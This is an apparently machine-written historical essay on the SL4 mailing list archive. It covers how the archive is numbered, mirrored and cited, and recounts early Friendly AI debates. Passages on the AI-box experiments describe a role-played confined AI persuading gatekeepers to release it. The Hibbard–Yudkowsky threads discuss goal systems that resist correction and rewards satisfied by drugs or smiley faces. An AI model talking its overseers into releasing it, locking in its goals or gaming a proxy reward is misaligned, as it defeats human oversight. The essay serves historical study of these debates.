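# The SL4 mailing list archive as a source for the history of Friendly AI

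## The SL4 list and what its archive contains

SL4 was an email list for discussing artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who was then twenty, started it in February 2000, and it was busiest in the first half of that decade. In July 2000 he also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Much of the early argument about "Friendly AI", his term for a superhuman AI designed to be benevolent and to stay so as it changes itself, took place on SL4. Historians can follow that argument day by day in the SL4 archive, the public web copy of the messages, which includes objections and second thoughts that finished papers leave out. The archive's reliability as a source depends first on what sort of list SL4 was and which conversations took place there.

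### Shock levels

The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky drew up in 1999 to sort people by how startling a future they can contemplate calmly. People at level 0 are comfortable with everyday technology, and people at level 1 with the kind of frontier technology a magazine might present, such as virtual reality. When Yudkowsky explained the scale in October 2000, his example for level 2 was galactic exploration. Level 3 includes human-equivalent AI and copying minds into computers. Level 4 is the Singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and the end of human life in any familiar form.

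Readers tended to take the scale as a measure of knowledge or enthusiasm. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, objected that he had meant it to measure what people could take in stride. By that test he put New Agers at about minus 3, since pyramids still impressed them. He admitted that nearly everyone used the levels the other way, and that he should probably revise the document. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, kept closer to his intention in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. It invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and added that they had probably chosen correctly if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky.

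Because the list was named after level 4, people joining it were expected to assume that superhuman intelligence was possible. Members also used the scale to rule out subjects. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, dismissed the legal consequences of transhumanism as "an SL3- topic". The archive therefore probably contains fewer early doubts about whether superhuman AI is possible than were expressed elsewhere.

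### Two earlier lists and an institute

SL4 had two forerunners. The first was the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humans beyond their present limits. The second was a small list that Yudkowsky announced to the Extropians in April 1999, for "Singularitarians" who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the new list's "original parent" and repeated complaints that it had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. He would approve each member himself, but was willing to relax his standards of dedication for "any random millionaire". Under the charter, discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable belonged on the Extropians list.

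The charter of this 1999 list almost certainly has the wrong month for the launch. It gives "Sunday, March 11th", but 11 March was a Thursday that year. In the announcement, sent on Monday 5 April, Yudkowsky asked people not to post before the launch on 11 April, which was a Sunday. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, also gives the March date.

The first SL4 message followed on 6 February 2000, according to the same chronology. SL4 allowed the philosophy that the 1999 charter had excluded, though its early messages were mixed. In March a member forwarded a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that new technologies might cause something like human extinction. Three weeks later Greg A (2000), the head of a software company, replied under the subject line *washington post article*. He proposed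 to extend humanity's control of the universe through "social automation", and offered a voicemail service as a working example. The archive preserves both the exchange and the credit-card advertisements that the list's free host put under each message.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its stated purpose, on its tax form, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From then on the Institute also used SL4 for announcements. In April 2003, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky reported there that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". A year later the new director posted the Institute's first bulletin to the list in full, leaving a detailed record of how small the Institute was. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, listed the donors of March and April and the amounts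 they gave, from $7,000 down to $10 a month, and asked for matching funds of $10,000 towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The planned AI project had two confirmed team members, one of them Yudkowsky.

The archive is harder for historians to interpret because Yudkowsky owned the list, set its subject, and lived on donations to the institute whose plans the members were discussing. In his February 2002 invitation to the first SL4 chat session, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he explained that SL4 was a moderated list with a "topic focus" rather than a "free speech" list, and that it usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Threads may therefore have ended for reasons other than a loss of interest.

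Critics also wrote at length on the list. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had written a book on superintelligent machines and argued for training them on human happiness. Ben Goertzel was building his own AI system and became the Institute's director of research in 2007. Other contributors included Michael Wilson, the cryptographic engineer Wei Dai, and Michael Anissimov, who became the Institute's advocacy director in 2004. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also appears in the archive. In a message of 1 October 2004, Wilson replied in turn to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Jeff Medina, Peter McCluskey, Marc Geddes, Randall Randall, Jeff Albright and Sebastian Hagen. Messages with "JOIN" in the subject line, in which new members briefly introduced themselves, can help identify less familiar names.

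### What members meant by seed AI and Friendly AI

"Seed AI" is the older of the two terms central to the list's arguments. In May 2000 Yudkowsky published a long paper on how to build one, and Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* quoted his definition of it as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". Humans write only the first version, which improves its own design, and each new version does the same until little of the design comes from humans. Yudkowsky objected to the word "machine" for this reason. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, from December 2002, he asked Hibbard whether it made sense to call a mind several generations removed from the one that humans built an artifact of humans.

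A seed AI needs to be a Friendly AI if its self-improvement is to end well. The capital letter marks a technical sense, which excludes a system that is merely polite or that behaves well only until it can edit itself. The reference text was Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", a book-length document that the Institute released as version 0.9 on 18 April 2001 and as version 1.0 on 15 June. It argues against expecting an AI to have human motives, such as selfishness or a wish to rebel, unless someone puts them there, and it also discusses the design of goal systems. List members shortened the title to CFAI, "Friendly AI" to FAI and "unfriendly AI" to UFAI, so a search for the full phrase will miss many messages.

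The hard part of the definition is "stay so", and Yudkowsky explained the problem to Hibbard. Suppose that an AI judges every possible future by its current goals, and that it also contains a module that changes those goals in response to experience. Once the AI can modify itself, it will judge the module by its current goals too. Changing its goals would lead it to produce a future that is worse by its current goals, so it deletes the module. Any mistake the programmers had made up to then becomes permanent; in Yudkowsky's phrase, the system "flash-freezes itself". His remedy is based on the way people treat a moral argument, as a claim about something outside themselves that they could be wrong about. An AI built this way could treat a correction as information about its real target, and would have a reason to keep the means of receiving it. Yudkowsky referred Hibbard to "Creating Friendly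 AI" for the details.

Quotations from the archive should be dated, because these meanings changed. By May 2004 the Institute's bulletin described "Creating Friendly AI" as an "informal precursor" to a formal theory still in progress, and that October Wilson wrote of "CFAI-era FAI" as a stage already past. People in the wider circle also used the term more loosely. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* proposes, as a last resort, a brute-force search by 2040 at the latest, which would try all possible code, perhaps with a genetic algorithm, until it found a Friendly AI. Wilson, who also called his goal Friendly AI, thought that anyone who used directed evolution on a general AI would hopelessly break whatever Friendliness system it had.

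### Reading an address

The message to Hibbard is at archive/0212/5877.html, where 0212 stands for December 2002 and 5877 is the message number. The page shows the subject, the sender's name and email address, and the date and time to the second (12 December 2002, 19:28:47, Mountain time), followed by the text. The last line names Hypermail, the program that turned the stored emails into linked web pages. Readers can find each page through indexes by thread, author and date. The text is close to what members received, apart from some web addresses that changed later.

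Quoting these messages takes some care because members answered each other point by point, and their mail programs added a ">" to the start of every quoted line in each round. On this page the unmarked lines are Yudkowsky's new ones, one mark means Hibbard's reply, two marks mean Yudkowsky's earlier message, and three mean the Hibbard message that began the exchange. A researcher can follow all four layers of the argument on one page, but the only attribution at the top is "Bill Hibbard wrote:", so a careless copyist could easily credit Hibbard with Yudkowsky's words. The older layers also contain only what the person replying chose to leave in.

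The SL4 Wiki, a set of jointly edited pages, was on the same website but separate from the messages, which often link to it. Emerson's bulletin, for example, links to a wiki page for would-be members of the AI team, titled "SoYouWantToBeASeedAIProgrammer". Each message has one author and one date, but a wiki page has several authors and may have changed since an email linked to it, so a reader who follows a link from 2004 may not see what readers saw then.

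### Estimating the traffic

Message numbers run on from one month to the next, but they are not a reliable measure of how busy the list was because they don't always follow date order. Greg A's reply of April 2000, from the list's first weeks, is number 21261. Hypermail numbers messages in the order in which it reads them from the stored mail, so the early mail must sit far down in that file, most likely because somebody added it after the rest.

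The remaining numbers seem to correspond to roughly one message each, though the evidence for this is weak. Hypermail stamps each page with the time it was generated, and the stamps on three pages fall within the same half-minute of 17 July 2013. The program took five seconds to get from number 5877 to 8569 and twenty to get from 8569 to 21261, which is about 540 and 635 numbers a second. These rates are close, given that the stamps show only whole seconds. A long run of unused numbers would have taken no time and caused a jump in the rate.

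Emerson's bulletin of 18 May 2004 is number 8569, and Wilson's message of 1 October is number 9898. The following estimates come from these two messages and the December 2002 message.

| Period | Numbers used | Messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2000 to 12 December 2002 | at least 5,877 | at least 170 |
| 12 December 2002 to 18 May 2004 | 2,692 | about 157 |
| 18 May to 1 October 2004 | 1,329 | about 297 |
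| 1 October 2004 to the end of 2010 | at most 11,362 | at most 151 |

The first row is a minimum because it leaves out the early mail, which has high message numbers. The last row is a maximum, but only if the early mail really is at the end of the file. That row stops just short of 2011, when someone proposed closing the list. Under those conditions, SL4 was a little quieter in 2003 than in its first three years, nearly doubled its pace in the summer of 2004, and afterwards averaged at most about half of that summer's rate. The numbers don't show when the decline began, and 2005 may have been busier still. A plausible cause of the summer peak is Yudkowsky's paper "Collective Volition", a new proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. It appeared around May 2004, and Wilson was still arguing about it in October.

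Message counts are also a poor measure of how much people wrote. Wilson's reply to at least eight people is several thousand words long, but it counts as one message, just as a two-line joke does.

### What never entered the archive

Private email is the archive's most obvious gap and the hardest to measure. The archive also lacks what people said in chat sessions, unless somebody pasted it into an email, though it has the invitations. By the end of 2002 these sessions took place on the first Wednesday of every month, and Yudkowsky (2002) announced the New Year's Day session in *Annual SL4 CHAT*. By late 2004 there was also a permanent chat room. According to the SL4 website's chat page, a dozen or more people were there at any hour, the room was much less formal than the list, and many of the same people used the Extropy Institute's room on the same server. The list therefore shows these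 people at their most formal. The Singularity Institute had its own separate volunteers' mailing list from October 2002 and a weekly volunteers' chat by 2004. Yudkowsky never released the transcripts of his AI-box experiments, role-plays in which he, as a confined AI, tried to talk another person into letting him out.

The SL4 archive also doesn't include the earlier lists. Members of the 1999 Singularitarian list had to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential. In *Singularitarians policy* (1999), Yudkowsky considered a weekly summary for the Extropians, perhaps with the names removed. Nobody archived the early years of the Extropians list, when members paid to belong and could not copy posts to outsiders. Yudkowsky learned this from another member in June 1999. He replied largely in capitals in *Re: Nextropians* (1999) and compared the loss of five years of posts to the burning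 of a library. The SL4 archive cannot replace any discussion of the safety of superhuman AI that took place on the Extropians list in those years.

Even after 2000, an argument could extend to other lists. Hibbard sent SL4 an email about AI risk, *Re: Two draft papers*, on 15 June 2006. The header of his own copy (Hibbard 2006) shows that he also sent it to the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list, the Extropy Institute's chat list and a list on artificial general intelligence. Message pages in the SL4 archive show the sender and the date but no other recipients, so someone who reads the exchange only there can't tell that an answer to Hibbard might be on one of the other three lists.

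## How the archive was preserved and how its text changed

The SL4 archive has had two web addresses, and its messages were numbered differently at each. In April 2001, Arctic Fox (2001) directed readers of the Extropians list to recent SL4 threads at sysopmind.com/archive-sl4/current in a reply headed *Making HAL Your Pal*. The archive was still on that site on 6 July 2002, when Yudkowsky (2002) sent the Extropians *AI-Box Experiments*, which had seven links to SL4 messages about the first two of those role-plays. Hibbard's copy of a message that Yudkowsky sent on 10 May 2003 shows that the list's email address was sl4@sl4.org by then. The archive probably moved to sl4.org between those two dates.

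### Translating an old address

Changing only the domain in an old sysopmind.com link is not enough to update it, because sl4.org numbers messages differently. Addresses on both sites include the year and month, but sysopmind.com restarted its message count each month, while sl4.org uses a running count. Yudkowsky's links for the first experiment, in March 2002, end in 0203/0079, 0203/0083, 0203/0087 and 0203/0092, and those for the second, in July, end in 0207/0066, 0207/0068 and 0207/0098. On sl4.org, a message he sent on 23 June 2002 has the number 4259.

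The later number of message 0207/0066 can be estimated from a link to another July 2002 message. Someone posted that link, which uses the later address 0207/4935, in Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment* on a forum for players of the game Eclipse Phase. If the numbers follow date order in that stretch, July begins after 4259 and no later than 4935, so the later number of 0207/0066 must lie between about 4325 and 5000. The July index can then be used to find the exact message, and the match can be checked because the three July messages should still be 2 and 30 numbers apart. Yudkowsky's present web page on the experiment may provide a quicker way to find it, since it has four links for the first test and three for the second, probably to the same seven messages in the same order.

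The later numbers may have stayed stable because the early mail was apparently placed at the end of the stored file. If it had been put at the front, every other message would have received a new number, and a second set of links would have broken.

### The 2011 proposal to close the list

By 2011 SL4 was nearly silent. On 13 March Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, emailed the list to propose closing it. He wanted somebody to publish all the emails as one compressed file and then turn off the mailing software. Few members answered, and they disagreed. In a second email he compared SL4's traffic with that of four livelier places: the Extropians' current list, the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky's serial *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4. Branwen also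 raised the proposal on LessWrong, and later unsubscribed from SL4, reporting that only spam had followed his last email.

People on LessWrong cared more about keeping the archive's links working than about keeping the list active. One user was content to see posting end but asked for individual messages to stay online, because he cited them in his comments. Another pointed out that the archive consisted of plain HTML files, which a web server could keep serving without an active list. Branwen worried about the domain name, which cost at least $8 a year. He was thinking as far ahead as 2070 and doubted that Yudkowsky would pay for that long. He guessed that sl4.org would be gone by 2030 at the latest.

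The Internet Archive had already captured the site in March 2009, with messages up to February of that year. Branwen made a second backup by copying the website page by page, and put it on Dropbox as a compressed file dated 15 May 2011.

Wei Dai had offered to import the list into Google Groups, which he expected to last, but he needed the raw mail in Unix mailbox format, a single text file of complete emails. Branwen's file held Hypermail's web pages, and Dai did not want to convert them back into emails. His own collection went back only to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for the raw archive a few years earlier and received no reply. Nobody else sent him one, and the plan stalled.

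### The mirror and the 2021 download

A mirror of the archive is now at sl4.weidai.com. It has the message pages and at least some of the rest of the site, including SL4's chat page, whose schedule stops in late 2004. The message pages carry a Hypermail date stamp of 17 July 2013, two years after Branwen made his copy, so the mirror cannot simply be his file at a new address.

The original server most likely produced those pages. They were made with Hypermail 2.1.5, the version that built pages for the Extropians archive in November 2002, and both sets give times in Mountain Time. SL4 also shared a server with the Extropy Institute. Someone installing Hypermail afresh in 2013 would be unlikely to choose a release more than ten years old. The timestamps are just after 4 a.m., when scheduled jobs often run, so the server may have rebuilt the archive every night. Whether or not it did, the raw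 mail that Dai had wanted in 2011 probably still existed two years later.

The latest firm date for a working archive at sl4.org is August 2021, when the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo posted *SL4 in more legible format* (Ngo, 2021) on LessWrong. He offered to pay for a copy that was easier to read, such as a single file. A respondent saved the archive's index by date, wrote a short Python script to fetch every message listed in it, and joined the pages into one HTML file of 128 MiB. If the archive has a little over 21,000 messages, each page averages about 6 kilobytes, including the navigation links.

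The file crashed Firefox, made Chromium very slow, and was full of stray "\n" marks because the script had saved Python's representation of each page instead of decoding the page into text. Another respondent recommended copying the site with wget and then running hypetombox.pl, which turns Hypermail pages back into a Unix mailbox. Dai had hoped to avoid this conversion ten years earlier, but it is still a practical way to get the messages into an email program, where a researcher can sort and search them.

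The Extropians list now has a much better tool for reading its archive. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a website that first covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors and later grew to 256,000 messages. Visitors can browse by author, thread or keyword tag, look up old jargon in a glossary, and follow dead links to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The tool does not cover SL4, so SL4 readers depend on Hypermail's indexes, general search engines or their own copies of the archive.

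### The replaced domain name

Messages on the mirror contain a web address that cannot have been in the original emails. Yudkowsky's signature in the December 2002 message to Hibbard gives the Institute's website as intelligence.org. According to Timelines, the Institute was using singinst.org by September 2000, began redirecting it to singularity.org in June 2012, and did not have a working site at intelligence.org until February 2013.

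Copies from outside SL4 show which address he used at the time:

| Message | Source of the copy | Institute's address |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, February 2002 | Extropians archive | singinst.org |
| Yudkowsky, 6 July 2002 | Extropians archive | singinst.org |
| Yudkowsky, 12 December 2002 | SL4 mirror | intelligence.org |
| Yudkowsky, 10 May 2003 | Hibbard's own copy | singinst.org |
| Emerson, 18 May 2004 | SL4 mirror | intelligence.org |

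The table compares five different messages, not two versions of one text. But the December message falls between two that have the older address, and the rest of its signature matches theirs. A stricter test would be to find the message of 10 May 2003 on the mirror and compare it with Hibbard's copy, which has singinst.org in all five places where the Institute's address appears.

The layout of Emerson's bulletin is separate evidence that its addresses originally used "singinst" rather than "intelligence". The header lines are centred with spaces. Those without an address have their midpoint near the 33rd column, while the midpoints of the four with an address are about two columns further right. Because "singinst" is four letters shorter than "intelligence", restoring it moves those midpoints two columns left, in line with the others. The line breaks also fit the older domain. The three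 longest lines of running text, at 73 to 75 characters, all include the address institute@intelligence.org, and with the older domain they would be no longer than 71.

A program almost certainly made the change. An editor repairing dead links would have had little reason to rename an old chat server, yet the bulletin places the volunteers' weekly meeting on a server called intelligence.org. It also gives Emerson an email address there, though he left the Institute in early 2009, four years before it moved to that domain. The new name appears inside quotations too, as when Hibbard quotes Yudkowsky's links in his own message of December 2002. The Institute's old name is still there in full, and links to other organisations kept their old domains. A search-and-replace for "singinst.org" would produce this pattern. This is an inference from the pages, without an account from anyone who ran the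 site.

If somebody made the replacement in the stored mail, it happened between February and 17 July 2013. Somebody could also have edited the finished web pages later, though a nightly rebuild would have overwritten those edits for as long as it ran. The most likely motive was to keep old links working. By August 2013 Singularity University, a separate organisation, was running singularity.org, where singinst.org had been redirecting. A similar change happened on LessWrong, where Anna's recruiting notice, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, carries an update from March 2010 but now shows an intelligence.org email address beside a link to singinst.org.

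The change does not affect anyone's argument, but it can mislead a historian. A reader who knows when the Institute adopted intelligence.org might suspect that a genuine message was written or edited after 2012. Searching the mirror for "singinst.org" will miss messages that once contained it. The change also makes linked documents harder to trace, because the Wayback Machine's captures of the Institute's early website, which start on 14 September 2000, are under singinst.org. To see the version of "Creating Friendly AI" that Hibbard could have read in 2002, a researcher has to put the old domain back into the link.

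There is little sign of other changes to the wording. In the December 2002 exchange, Hibbard wrote "You've just arguing over the definition of words", and the slip survives both in his own message and in Yudkowsky's reply, which quotes it. Somebody who tidied one page by hand would probably have left the other as it was. However, this checks only one short passage, and it would not detect a program that altered every page in the same way.

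Dates can also differ between copies simply because of time zones. The archive shows Mountain time even for Wilson, who wrote from a British email account. Hibbard's copy of Yudkowsky's message is dated 12:14 a.m. US Eastern time on 10 May 2003. That was still the evening of 9 May in Mountain time, so the archive should list the message under 9 May.

### Citing a message

1. Copy the sender, subject, date, time and time zone from the top of the page. Together they identify the message in any copy, whatever its number.
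2. Add the later address, the copy consulted and its Hypermail date. For example: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky, "Re: FAI and SSSM", SL4, 12 December 2002, 19:28:47 MST, archive/0212/5877, mirror copy generated 17 July 2013.
3. If the starting point is a sysopmind.com address, keep the month and ignore the message number. Find the message in that month's index by its author and subject.
4. Before quoting a link to the Institute's website, look for the message in the Internet Archive's capture of March 2009, which predates the new domain. If it is missing there, quote the link as it stands and note that it probably read singinst.org.
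5. Save the page to the Internet Archive and cite that capture as well, in case sl4.org or the mirror goes offline.

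## The threads that later writers return to

From December 2002 to June 2006, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on SL4 about whether a superhuman AI would be safe if human happiness were its reward. The mirror has their 2002 messages. Hibbard also put copies of the main messages from 2003 and 2006 on his University of Wisconsin web pages, which still contain the Institute's old web address.

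### Happiness as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to repeat behaviour that is rewarded and avoid behaviour that is penalised. Hibbard proposed making human happiness the reward and human unhappiness the penalty. He argued that people are mostly selfish and behave well largely because of social pressure, which the very powerful can escape, whereas a machine could have better values from the start.

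Yudkowsky objected that such a system would "short out" once it could modify itself. This was the argument about deleted modules described earlier, that an AI that judges everything by its current goals will remove any part of itself that changes those goals. On 12 December 2002 Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky must be imagining a crude learner. He said a good one has to solve the "temporal credit assignment problem", working out which earlier actions led to a later reward, which requires a simulation of the world. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had already assumed a simulation and couldn't see what difference it made. If anything, he argued, a simulation would let the AI foresee that its goals were going to change.

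Hibbard gave a better answer on 13 December. He said the system would predict how each change to itself would affect its values and refuse harmful changes, so it would stay "locked into serving human happiness". He asked whether any sane mother would alter her brain so that she no longer loved her children. He also denied that reinforcement learning could be removed from the system. He argued that no mind can predict the universe perfectly, so every mind must keep learning.

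Yudkowsky and Hibbard were describing different designs. In Yudkowsky's version, reinforcement rewrites the AI's goals, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of the reinforcement. In Hibbard's, the goal stays fixed and reinforcement only improves the behaviour that serves it, so the AI has a reason to keep the reinforcement. Hibbard's answer works for his own design, but an AI that protects its values from change will protect a mistaken value just as firmly.

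Yudkowsky had already asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people wanted, and how the design would recover from the programmers' philosophical errors. Hibbard replied that getting what he wanted made him happy. He added that the machine's values could still drift "under human control", because they depended on whatever made people happy. That allows for changes in human taste, but it doesn't help if the programmers have defined happiness wrongly. Hibbard said only that recovery from error was a major issue for any design, and referred Yudkowsky to two sections of his book.

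### The case for regulation

The argument turned to politics the following spring, when Hibbard (2003) posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and a list on artificial general intelligence on 9 May. He accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring the political process. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, whose owners would give the AIs their own values: profit for corporations, political and military power for governments. He thought only regulation, backed by a public movement and enforced by an agency, could make the AIs protect everybody. He also complained that the guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, and that "Creating Friendly AI" gave a young AI no definite values to learn from before it became superintelligent.

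Yudkowsky answered within a day. He conceded that "Creating Friendly AI" was "confessedly incomplete" and that no theory of Friendly AI was finished until it specified how to teach the AI. But he conceded almost nothing on politics. He thought people would destroy the world by accident, and that anyone fighting over an AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because a builder with such small aims would lack the understanding to make the AI carry them out. He listed six assumptions he found in Hibbard's case and rejected them all, including the assumptions that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

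On 26 May Hibbard replied with a long message that compared three policies. He thought prohibition was impossible, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". He also answered nine objections to regulation. He argued that having to hide computers and staff would hinder secret projects, while a government could fund safe AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and hoped that the richer democracies would finish first.

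Hibbard's case depends heavily on timing. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades after that, and he granted that regulation would come too late if events moved faster than governments could. His case also requires something that inspectors can check. For this he relied on his reward, which he thought programmers could build with then-current or near-future software for recognising emotion in faces, voices and body language.

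Yudkowsky attacked that reward on 29 May. He argued that "Euphoride", apparently a drug that induces bliss, would satisfy it, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that the AI would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard appealed again to the AI's simulation of the world and its long-term predictions, but predicting better what will happen doesn't change what an AI counts as happiness.

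The same day, Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard linked to Yudkowsky's comments as evidence of the Institute's contempt for the public. Hibbard's copy of the message has ellipses before and after the passage, so anyone quoting it should first find the full message on SL4.

### The 2006 dispute over a quotation

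Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He quoted a paragraph Hibbard had published in 2001 about hard-wiring machines to value signs of human happiness, and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. He also discussed a US Army neural network that was meant to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to recognise cloudy days.

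On 5 June 2006 Hibbard complained to the list that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's, and that a superintelligence would not mistake a smiley face for a person. He also said he had changed his design. In a 2004 paper, the machine kept learning to recognise people and their happiness, with their agreement as the reward, instead of relying on a fixed recogniser.

Yudkowsky explained the next day why he had criticised Hibbard by name. The book's editors wanted him to quote named people, but most of the arguments he was criticising came from conversations and email lists, and people don't expect emails "composed in thirty minutes" to meet the standards of a journal. Hibbard had published his argument in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal. That description looks wrong, since the chapter cites *Computer Graphics*, a publication of the computing society ACM's graphics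 group, and Hibbard later called the piece a column. Still, the piece was published, and Yudkowsky was entitled to criticise it. He offered a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply.

The technical point is clearest in Yudkowsky's second reply, of 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling human, but he worried about which of them it would classify as good. Suppose programmers train an AI with three smiles as good examples and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad ones. Later it meets smiley faces for the first time. A rule that accepts them and a rule that rejects them both fit the training examples. Nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the programmers meant, and more intelligence doesn't supply that information.

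This refutes Hibbard's charge that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine clever enough to rule the galaxy yet too stupid to recognise a face. Hibbard accepted on 15 June that "classify" was the better word, then argued that an AI would adopt the human consensus if its reward was agreeing with humans. Yudkowsky had already given a counterexample, tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which shows that the programmers would still have to specify what counts as agreement and who counts as human. But Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had not proved that every reinforcement learner must fail. The example with the smiles shows a danger that intelligence alone won't remove.

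Neither man changed his position much further on the list. Hibbard repudiated hard-wired values but wasn't sure they would inevitably lead to disaster. In his public *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason", a phrase Yudkowsky quoted in a later essay, *Magical Categories*. Six years after the reply, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake: the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this made the smiley-face argument moot, but the problem is close to the first half of Yudkowsky's May 2003 objection, about euphoride, which has had far less attention than the mannequins and smiley faces.

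### Goertzel on building first

Ben Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast an AI would grow and how much theory its builders needed beforehand. The earliest substantial statement of his view is an SL4 message of 1 October 2000, which also survives in the Extropians archive because Brian Atkins forwarded it there the next day. Goertzel had no "~big~ concerns" about an AI turning evil from motives of its own. He expected AIs to grow up serving people, without a history of predators and prey, and he worried more about evil humans using them.

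Goertzel attached part of a forthcoming book on Webmind, the AI system his company was developing for the internet. A programmer could make a Webmind compassionate, he wrote, by having its happiness rise when those around it were happy. A selfish Webmind would then gain an advantage, and the others would have to shun it, though it might learn to hide its selfishness. He thought Webminds might be able to rewrite their own code within a decade or so. This made him optimistic, because they could adapt faster than humans and edit out violent impulses. Yudkowsky thought self-modification was where a badly designed AI would become dangerous.

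On 24 October Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Goertzel was thinking of an AI whose intelligence grew slowly while it operated inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. The two had put off a fuller discussion until Yudkowsky could read the newly released documents on Webmind's design and Goertzel could read a section on Friendly AI that Yudkowsky had not yet published.

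Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001, and Goertzel described the closure a week later in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). He praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

Goertzel's best criticism of Yudkowsky's design came on 8 March 2002, in a message about his next system, Novamente. Goertzel (2002) explained in *Novamente goal system* that Novamente stored its knowledge and goals as a network of nodes and links. He could imitate Yudkowsky's design by keeping one node, "MaximizeFriendliness", constantly active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as means to that one, but he doubted that the goal would survive. If the AI made a small error while modifying itself and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it would use that poorer judgement to guide the next modification, and the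 errors might build up. Ordering it never to change its concept of Friendliness wouldn't help much, because a concept gets its meaning from its links to all the others, and those would change.

Goertzel worried about drift, while Yudkowsky later told Hibbard that goals would freeze. Both could be right, because an AI may try to keep its goal fixed and fail. Goertzel's remedy was to keep the AI in constant contact with friendly humans, since people who talk to each other tend to keep the same concepts. He admitted he couldn't show this would work.

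Goertzel and Yudkowsky returned to the stability of goal systems on 3 May 2002, in a thread called "supergoal stability". Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, where informal arguments about stability had misled people until they learned about chaos. He expected the real study of goal systems to begin only when there were AIs as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment on. Yudkowsky replied that if an observer of a finished Friendly AI saw only a "complex nonlinear dynamic", and not a mind trying to improve itself, its builders had "screwed up the job completely". He described what success would look like but didn't explain how anyone could test for it. Goertzel's plan would work only if AI stayed at the level of a chimpanzee long enough for the experiments.

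By 23 May 2003 Goertzel had identified the speed of growth as the main issue between Hibbard and the Institute. In a message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel said he expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which "doesn't really bring much reassurance". If Yudkowsky's description of him in 2000 was fair, Goertzel had moved some way towards the faster scenario. But he did not come to accept that theory had to be complete before building began. In a later essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he said he had still not seen a clear logical argument for the Institute's view that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably end in disaster.

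### The AI-box record

According to Timelines, Yudkowsky played the confined AI against Nathan Russell on 8 March 2002, David McFadzean on 4–5 July 2002 and Carl Shulman on 21 August 2005. Each time, the announced result was that the gatekeeper released the AI. A wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, reports five runs in all, the two in 2002 and three later ones, with Yudkowsky winning three and losing two.

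Yudkowsky's summary of 6 July 2002 described a conversation of at least two hours in a private chat channel, with $10 for the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in. Three days later Yudkowsky confirmed that he was keeping the conversations secret. He didn't want readers to say they would not have been convinced, and thought the result would be harder to dismiss if they didn't know what had happened. Someone suggested letting outsiders question the next gatekeeper in public beforehand to see how committed he was. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to propose it next time.

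The SL4 messages can establish who took part, when, and what they reported afterwards. A gatekeeper's own statement is better evidence of the result than Yudkowsky's, so it matters who sent each of the seven messages from 2002. The messages can't show what was said in the chat or how strongly a gatekeeper wanted to keep the AI in. Five runs with volunteers and small stakes are too few to estimate how often people would let the AI out, and counting only the three famous runs gives the false impression that Yudkowsky always won.

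### The Institute's notices

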